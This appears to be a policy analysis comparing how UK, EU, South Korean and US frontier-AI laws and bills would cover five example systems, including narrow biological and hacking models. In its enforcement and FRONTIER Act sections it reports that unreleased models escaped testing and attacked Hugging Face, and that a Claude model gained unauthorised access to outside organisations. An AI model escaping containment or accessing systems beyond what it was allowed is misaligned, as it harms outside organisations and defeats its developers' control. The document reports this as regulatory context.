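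The committee's report, published on 18 November, listed ten gaps in the UK's rules. The government has no statutory power to obtain models for testing, and developers have no general duty to report serious incidents. Nobody can order a company to halt a dangerous release. The committee said that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee action when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe. In a June debate, a member of the House of Lords had contrasted the government's legislation on cybersecurity with its hesitation over AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

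The critics have the better case on this point, judging by DSIT's own test. Some developers withheld models from the Institute in 2024, and eight of the 20 companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul had not published one by late 2025. This record makes it hard to be confident that all the relevant companies will keep voluntary promises. Whether a law would work better depends on how foreign companies would respond, and neither ministers nor their critics have offered much evidence about that.

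Neither side has paid much attention to narrow tools. Ministers have no early access to a British university's protein-design tool, so the fear of losing American models is no reason to exempt it. A better objection to regulating it is that people could still download similar tools from abroad. The Commons committee distinguished frontier AI from tools that only perform a specific task, and wrote most of its recommendations for frontier developers. Two of its ideas could apply to narrow models, depending on the drafting: stronger safeguards before a developer releases a model it cannot recall, and making it a crime to misuse models for harm.

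The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, made a broader proposal in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It called for a law with stricter duties for riskier uses and a new body to oversee the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). Such a law could cover narrow models. However, the committee concentrated on problems such as discrimination, privacy and the lack of remedies, and a protein-design tool used for ordinary medical research might count as low-risk under rules written for those problems.

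### The five systems under UK rules

As of early December 2026, no UK law specifically requires the developers of the five example systems to test them for dangerous capabilities before release. The table shows which category each system would probably fall into under DSIT's 2024 definitions, whether the binding duties DSIT considered would have covered it, and what applies now.

| System | 2024 category | Covered by the proposed duties? | What applies now |
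|---|---|---|---|
| A: very large general-purpose model | Highly capable general-purpose AI | Yes | Institute testing, if the developer agrees |
| B: open biological sequence model | Highly capable narrow AI, if it matches the best | No | Institute testing, if the Institute chooses |
| C: university protein-design tool | Probably none | No | Nothing aimed at the tool itself |
| D: mid-sized model with hacking skills | Agentic AI, if it can complete long tasks | Unlikely | Institute testing, if the developer agrees; possibly rules under the cyber bill later |
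| E: abuse-image model | None | No | Criminal law |

DSIT seems to have had models like B in mind for its narrow category, but belonging to the category has no legal consequences. C is probably too small to match the best models and may not be a foundation model at all. The government's guidance on screening DNA orders might stop someone from making one of C's designs, but it doesn't require C's developers to restrict the tool.

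The duties DSIT considered would probably not have applied to D, because they were for developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems. A threshold that gave enough weight to hacking tests might have included it. E is the only one of the five that is illegal because of its purpose. A criminal offence covers tools made to produce child sexual abuse images, regardless of how much computing power was used to build the tools.

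## The EU and South Korea: a model must be general before its size matters

The EU and South Korea have passed the kind of AI law that the UK government has repeatedly declined to introduce. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Both laws apply their strictest model-safety duties mainly to models trained with very large amounts of compute. Under the EU law, a model must be general-purpose before its training compute matters, so a narrow model is exempt from these duties however dangerous it is. The Korean law does not state this condition, but its compute threshold is so high that the effect is much the same.

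### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office. *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition, which does not mention danger, depends on what the model can do, so a company cannot take its model out of the category just by advertising a single use.

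Lawmakers did not say how many tasks count as a wide range. The Commission tried to settle this in July 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. It thought a full list of tasks was unworkable, so it used training compute and type of output instead. A model will usually count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Computer code counts as text. The Commission gave most weight to language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

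The figure of 10^23 builds on one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. It says that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with exactly a billion parameters would reach the threshold at

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13, or about 17 trillion tokens

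A model with ten billion parameters would need only a tenth as many. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold but raised it because several of its smaller example models came from academic groups and research nonprofits. It considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover.

The threshold is only a guide. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks isn't general-purpose even if it passes the threshold, and in exceptional cases a model below the threshold can qualify because it can do many tasks. The Commission gave eight examples of models that could be too narrow even at 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold. They include models that transcribe speech, sharpen images, play chess, forecast weather or generate music, but no biological models.

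System B, the nonprofit's biological sequence model, used about 22 times the threshold compute. It outputs letters that stand for DNA bases. These are literally text, but B cannot use them to hold a conversation or reason about the world, so it doesn't generate language as the Commission uses the word. The guidelines therefore suggest that B is not general-purpose, unless someone shows it is one of the exceptions.

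Once a model counts as general-purpose, its provider (roughly, whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name) has some fairly light duties. The provider must write technical documentation for companies that build on the model and, if asked, for regulators. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duty. None of these duties requires testing the model for dangerous capabilities.

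### Systemic risk

The testing duties apply to a smaller class, general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under one of the two routes in *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 figure common in US state laws.

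A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed or will pass this threshold. Providers plan their computing use in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and sometimes to send the notification before training ends. They report the estimate to two significant figures and explain how they reached it.

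The provider can argue that its model does not belong in the class, for example because it scores far below the best models on benchmarks. The provider bears the burden of proof and must carry out the stricter duties while the Commission decides. The provider cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of complying with the duties. The Commission says that the standard for "most advanced" changes over time. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations might have been among the best in 2024 and have a good case for leaving the class now.

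The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as part of the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It can do this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Under Annex XIII of the Act, it must consider the model's size, data and compute, its types of input and output, its benchmark results, its autonomy and tools, and its number of users. A model counts as having a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. From six months after designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider.

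Under *Article 55*, providers of models in this class must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Those that don't must show the Commission that they have an adequate alternative. Most of the relevant companies have signed the code, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

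CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared the code's safety and security chapter with the Seoul company commitments, an Anthropic proposal and six US state bills. All nine texts require a developer to write a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them and publish at least a shortened version of the framework. The EU therefore made much of the Seoul promise enforceable. It also went further than the US bills by including societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation. The Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators.

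CSIS concluded that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law. This is true of general-purpose models, the subject of the comparison, but the EU doesn't necessarily cover more of the dangerous tools.

### Whether a biological model could qualify

The AI Act excludes narrow biological models at several points. Both routes in Article 51 begin with the words "a general-purpose AI model", and so does the compute presumption. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match the capabilities of the best general-purpose models, and systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Systemic risk can include harm to public health, such as a pandemic, but only if the harm comes from a general-purpose model. A model that could only design viruses would fail the first test, however well it designed them.

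Annex XIII applies only to decisions about general-purpose models, so it can't make a narrow model general. It lists a model's "specific type of inputs and outputs (e.g. biological sequences)" among the things the Commission should consider, which is some evidence that biological models can enter the class. But the example is probably there because general-purpose models can also handle DNA and protein sequences. A chatbot that reads and writes DNA may be more dangerous than one that cannot, and the Commission can take this into account when deciding whether to designate it.

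A better argument is that Article 3 doesn't say the tasks must come from different fields. A model like B might predict the effects of mutations, find genes, annotate genomes and design new sequences, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* already lists the DNA model Evo 2 as general-purpose AI. The Commission's guidelines allow exceptions for models that don't meet the usual criterion, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation. If B counts as general-purpose on these grounds, the Commission could compare it with other models of biological sequences rather than with language models such as Claude, because the annex refers to the state of the art "for each modality", meaning each type of input or output.

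The Commission could adopt this reading, but only by stretching the Act. Its own examples count the modelling of "weather patterns or physical systems" as a narrow set of tasks, although one could divide that work into tasks as finely as biology. Recital 111 also says that the thresholds and benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors of generality". The reading would cover B because B is versatile, so it would equally cover a harmless model with the same range. It would not cover C, the university's protein-design tool, or a tool built only to make toxins more potent.

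B's makers could also argue that the Act's model rules don't cover them, because the rules apply when someone supplies a model in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. A nonprofit that puts weights online for other researchers could say that it isn't engaged in commercial activity.

### High-risk uses and exemptions

The AI Act also sets strict duties for high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is used for, so a narrow system can qualify. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess students, decide who can get credit or public benefits, or help the police and courts. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk. Developers must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight, although the EU has postponed most of these duties until December 2027 or later.

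Designing proteins in a laboratory is not on the list. If a company built C into a medical device, the device might qualify as high-risk, but this would be because of the risk to patients. The Act requires developers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which could include someone using C to design a toxin, only if their system is already high-risk. The list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, but not components used only for cybersecurity. Selling D to a grid operator to find flaws in its software would therefore not normally make D high-risk.

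The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. C might qualify for the research exemption even if it met the other tests. That exemption is reasonable because it spares scientists paperwork, but research laboratories are also the most likely source of a toxin-design tool. The EU deals with orders for dangerous DNA in separate biotechnology rules.

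### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which the AI Office and a company discuss how the company assesses risks. If these fail, the Commission can demand information or access to a model for testing. Under Article 93, it can also request that a company reduce a risk, or restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

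*Article 101* caps fines at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the cap is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must keep fines proportionate. It can fine a provider for refusing to cooperate as well as for breaking the underlying rules, as Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web. The same outlet reported that Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model with the EU, which had been asking for months. The UK's AI Security Institute still depends on companies agreeing to share their models.

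Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office can only issue fines and cannot restrict models in the European market. This is hard to reconcile with Article 93, which covers "requests" to restrict a model, because a provider that ignores such a request can be fined. Scannell is more convincing when he argues that a restriction may achieve little if people can still get the model online, as they can with open weights.

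The first cases concern models that escaped during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. MLex reported that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by early September. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

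The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Any case will have to overcome the research exemption. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development on models before they are placed on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models at that stage. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the escapes. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case.

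Other parts of the text help the Commission. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. The guidelines start a model's life cycle at the main pre-training run, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before the model is finished. Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses of a model but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But all these duties fall on a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who places a model on the market. OpenAI is certainly the provider of its released models, but it is less clear whether it was already the provider of the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

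The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose to gather data. Some people put more weight on this limit because the agents broke into a real company's servers, which are plainly outside the laboratory, but nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Commission would do better to argue that the companies assessed the risks badly before the tests began. According to Bloomberg's sources, that could count as a breach even during internal research.

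Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". A company does need to know before a test whether the law applies to it. Lagodinsky thinks the EU would have to update the Act if the exemption covers the escapes. Neither outcome would affect narrow tools, since the duties in dispute apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk.

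### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. It applies to foreign companies whose AI affects users or the market in South Korea. Large foreign companies without an office there must appoint a local representative. AI used only for national defence or security is exempt.

The Act's safety duties apply only to AI systems that meet three conditions. The system's training compute must exceed a threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations in an enforcement decree. The system must also use the most advanced AI technology of its time, and its risks must be capable of affecting people's lives, physical safety or basic rights widely and seriously. Companies responsible for such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle. They must also have a way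 to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

Neither the Act nor the decree requires the system to be general-purpose. In principle, an enormous model trained only on DNA could meet all three conditions, so the Korean law could cover slightly more narrow AI than the EU's. The difference matters little for now, because B falls far short of 10^26 and small protein-design tools fall much further short. The third condition would suit a dangerous biological tool well, but the first condition excludes C.

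The Korean threshold is also ten times higher than the EU's, and the ministry, unlike the Commission, has no power to designate smaller models. A Korean company that trained a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have to evaluate the model and report incidents to the EU if it sold the model there, but would have none of the special safety duties in Korea.

A separate class, high-impact AI, is defined by how a system is used. It covers systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loans and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. Companies must check in advance whether their product is in this class, and can ask the ministry to confirm. If it is, they must manage its risks, explain its results as far as is technically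 possible, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records. As in the EU, the list covers AI that makes or influences decisions in sensitive settings. Protein research isn't on it, although a hospital product based on that research could be covered.

The Act also imposes transparency duties on providers of generative AI, who must tell users that a product uses it and label what it produces. It defines generative AI as systems that produce text, sound, images "and other" outputs by imitating their input data. This definition is broad enough that it might cover a commercial protein-design service, but labeling a toxin's sequence would not make the toxin any safer.

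The maximum administrative fine in South Korea is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, while the EU's maximum is at least €15 million. The ministry can fine a company for neglecting the safety duties only if the company disobeys an order to correct the problem. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so none are likely before late January 2027. During that time the ministry plans to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights. For a company like OpenAI, breaking the Korean law would mainly damage its reputation and its relations with the government.

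### The five systems under both laws

The table assumes that D's training took between 10^23 and 10^25 operations and that its developer sells it in both places.

| System | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| A: very large general-purpose model | Systemic-risk duties | Safety duties, if it meets the other two conditions |
| B: open biological sequence model | Probably no model duties | No safety duties |
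| C: university protein-design tool | No model duties | No safety duties |
| D: mid-sized model with hacking skills | Basic duties; systemic-risk duties if the Commission designates it | Transparency duties only |
| E: abuse-image model | Outside the model tiers | Outside the safety and high-impact classes |

The laws differ most over D. Under the EU guidelines, its extra training in finding software flaws doesn't create a new model, because the original developer did the work. Another company that modified D would become the provider of a new model only if it used more than about a third of the original compute. The Commission could designate D if its hacking ability made its capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and Annex XIII lets officials consider test results, autonomy and tools. But the Commission would first have to find out about D, probably most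 likely through an alert from the scientific panel, since a model below 10^25 FLOP doesn't trigger a notification. South Korean officials would have no way to bring D under the safety duties, even if they learned that it was the best hacking model in the world.

E can produce images from text, one of the outputs listed in the EU guidelines, but it is small and does only one thing. The EU's list of banned practices and criminal law in EU member states and South Korea are more relevant to E than either tier.

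## US state laws and bills in Congress: compute plus company size

Congress has passed nothing comparable to the EU's AI Act or South Korea's AI Basic Act, but California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI. All three cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would override much of these laws and create a national system that groups developers into three sizes. The state laws place no duties on the makers of narrow models, and the bill would affect them only in unusual cases.

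### Three similar state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law. Illinois followed in July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

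The laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one that its developer trained on a broad data set and designed for "generality of output", and that people can adapt to many different tasks. Developers have to count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training.

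Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, and a large one if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that New York originally covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The state later adopted California's definition. It also cut its maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

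A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The company must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

Smaller frontier developers have far fewer obligations. When they release a model, they must publish basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must report serious incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but they don't have to test the model for dangerous capabilities. New York's main penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident might not be fined.

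| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must register with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

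Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and the company's own framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework is good. In the engrossed version of the bill, which lawmakers amended before final passage, the framework and audit duties do not start until January 2028.

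Publishing and reporting are light duties. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right way to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these laws also allow penalties for companies that break their own promises.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that all three laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same way. It is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human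 oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. A model that helps a human hacker falls outside this definition unless it acts largely on its own, however much damage the hacker does.

### Why narrow and distilled models escape

System B, the nonprofit's biological sequence model, used about 2 percent of the threshold compute. Even a much larger version might not qualify, because its makers trained it on biological data and didn't design it for general output. The two conditions more clearly exclude System C, the university's protein-design tool.

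Developers can also keep a model below the compute threshold by distilling it from a larger one. The laws count the operations used to train and modify a model, but not those used to train the larger model it was distilled from. If OpenAI distilled a 10^26-operation model into one that took 10^24 operations to train, the small model would not be a frontier model, even if it kept a dangerous skill.

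According to CSIS, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act addressed this problem by covering distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, probably because of concern about the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. CSIS pointed out that naming one technique would miss small, powerful models made in other ways. This is a good reason to write a broader rule, but legislators later removed the provision without replacing it.

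The laws take some account of narrow tools that a frontier model uses. If a frontier model causes harm in combination with other software, the laws exclude that harm only if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. If a chatbot ran a protein-design program for someone who could not have used it alone, and the result was a weapon, the exclusion would not apply. A large developer should therefore consider such combinations in its framework. The maker of the protein-design program would still have no duties.

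In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which also leaves out smaller, specialized models. SB 53 omits SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuned models, but its duties are lighter, so it matters less which models it covers.

Lawmakers narrowed the definition in SB 1047 as they amended the bill. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes two versions. In May 2024 the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, *or* with enough compute that one could expect it to perform as well as such a model had in 2024. The performance test would have kept capable models covered as training became more efficient. The final version required more than 10^26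 operations *and* a training cost above $100 million, so it would have stopped covering some large models as computing became cheaper.

Bills in other states vary more. Massachusetts S. 2630 uses the same tests as California. According to CSIS, Michigan H.B. 4668 would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all their models in the previous year. At the rate Heim and Koessler used, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the Michigan bill could reach models well below the usual threshold. It would still not cover B, which cost only about $1.5 million and whose nonprofit developer is unlikely to have spent $100 million in a year.

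### The FRONTIER Act's definitions and tiers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The bill grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages that he and Trahan had released in June, which would have blocked some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). More than 200 state legislators signed a letter opposing that provision, and the new bill limits the states less.

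The bill copies the states' definitions of a foundation model and a frontier model. A model that meets only two of the three conditions for a foundation model is exempt, whatever its training compute. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is slightly broader than the states', because it includes help with a "cyber weapon". Help with any weapon counts if it "is not publicly available", whereas the states require "expert-level" help.

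The FRONTIER Act would also require companies to report more incidents than New York and Illinois do. Those states require companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, whereas the bill treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident. In July, OpenAI's models escaped and attacked Hugging Face. That incident would probably have been reportable as a loss of control under the bill, but not under either state's law.

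The bill has three tiers of developers, each with all the duties of the tier below. It measures revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register with the government |
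| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the safety measures are adequate |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks. Most violations could each carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day. A company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe as much as $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

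The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. This is odd, because the bill also requires the Under Secretary to set them at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and to consider improvements in algorithms. These improvements let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

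Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, would let the Under Secretary raise or lower the compute threshold. He would also cover foundation models that score high enough on official tests of dangerous capabilities. These changes could bring in D, the mid-sized model with hacking skills, but not C, because it is not a foundation model, so they would only partly address narrow AI.

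### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

An independent verification organisation is a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, which must show that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for assessing models. It would have access to a very large developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would then have a week to give its opinion of the proposed fixes.

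The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't explain how to compare, for example, faster medical research with a small chance of a pandemic, so two competent verifiers could disagree about the same model. King sees an advantage in leaving technical judgments to specialists who compete for work, but the developer chooses and pays its verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The main protection is that the Under Secretary can revoke a verifier's licence, for instance if it approves models that turn out to be inadequately protected.

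A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The procedure has two stages:

- The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent, and it can ask for a quick hearing.
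- The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at the time.

A federal court in Washington could review final orders. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to up to ten years in prison.

The Secretary can issue an order only to a frontier developer, and the order must name at least one frontier model. The Secretary could not use this power against a newly released program that reliably designed deadly toxins, even if it posed a greater and more immediate danger than any chatbot.

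Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order suspending a model also applies to fine-tuned and merged versions of it, and to any model that someone later trains "in substantial part" on its outputs. A small biology model distilled from a suspended chatbot could therefore fall under an order even though it is narrow. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act together with them. An unrelated laboratory that had collected the chatbot's answers might not have to comply. Models distilled before the order would not be covered either, unless the Secretary could name them as frontier models in their own right.

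Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. This limit would not apply to narrow models, so the government could still use any other powers it has over them.

### What states could still do about biological tools

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the targets are laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether existing duties would survive, but the sponsors evidently meant to replace them.

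The bill's effect on a state law about protein-design tools is less clear. The bill restricts state rules about "an AI model", not just a frontier model, and its definition of an AI developer could include a university laboratory. However, the parts on disclosure and auditing depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk from frontier models. A state could probably still require C's makers to publish the results of toxicity tests or hire an auditor, because the danger from C would not meet that definition, however many people it could kill.

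A state law on incident reports would be more vulnerable to preemption. The bill's part on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and refers to "catastrophic harm", which the bill does not define. A company could argue that Congress had stopped states from requiring such reports about any AI model. The state could reply that this part is headed "Frontier AI incident reporting", and that Congress was unlikely to ban state reporting rules for tools it had not regulated itself. The second reading is more sensible, but a court would have to decide.

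The bill would not stop states from acting outside the three areas. For example, a state could still forbid people to publish the weights of a model built to design toxins, require developers to check who downloads one, or require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. The bill also preserves laws that apply to everyone and most rules on how people use AI. States would therefore lose much of their power over the models that the federal government planned to regulate but keep most of their power over narrow tools, which none of the three enacted laws covers.

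### Anthropic's draft and the prospects for a federal law

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, but Anthropic's draft would make it much harder for the government to block a release. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order and prove its case, and the court would not defer to the department's expertise (Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026)). Evaluators could certify themselves and would not need a licence.

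Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He cites Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects uncertified auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. Anthropic had some reason to fear arbitrary orders, since in June the federal government used export controls to keep non-citizens from using two of its models. But Calvin's criticism is strong, because a court could protect companies from such orders and still weigh both kinds of harm.

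Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. It would override state frontier laws much as the FRONTIER Act would, but would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that this part was "not precise enough". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company promised to revise it. The dispute was about how to control frontier developers, and neither side proposed to regulate narrow models.

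The FRONTIER Act went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress had not passed a federal standard by early December. If the FRONTIER Act has not become law when the current Congress ends in January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

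Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the result could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trahan will be in the majority, which may help a revised bill, but her party may want stronger rules than Obernolte accepted.

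### The argument over company size

Supporters of size tiers want to regulate the few companies that build the most advanced models without burdening everyone else. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". King says that checking whether a company followed its own framework takes little time, but judging whether the framework is adequate takes longer, so he would require that judgment only for the largest companies.

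Few companies are involved. CSIS reported that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, listed only three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. The number above the threshold is probably higher now, because companies have since released stronger models, but few start-ups are likely to have developed them.

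Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. *Legal Considerations* points out that compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are a proxy for risk. Revenue is even further removed from risk because it depends partly on how many customers a company has. An AI laboratory with $100 million in annual revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years would not count as large under the state laws, but it would under the FRONTIER Act. The Act is better in this respect because it considers spending.

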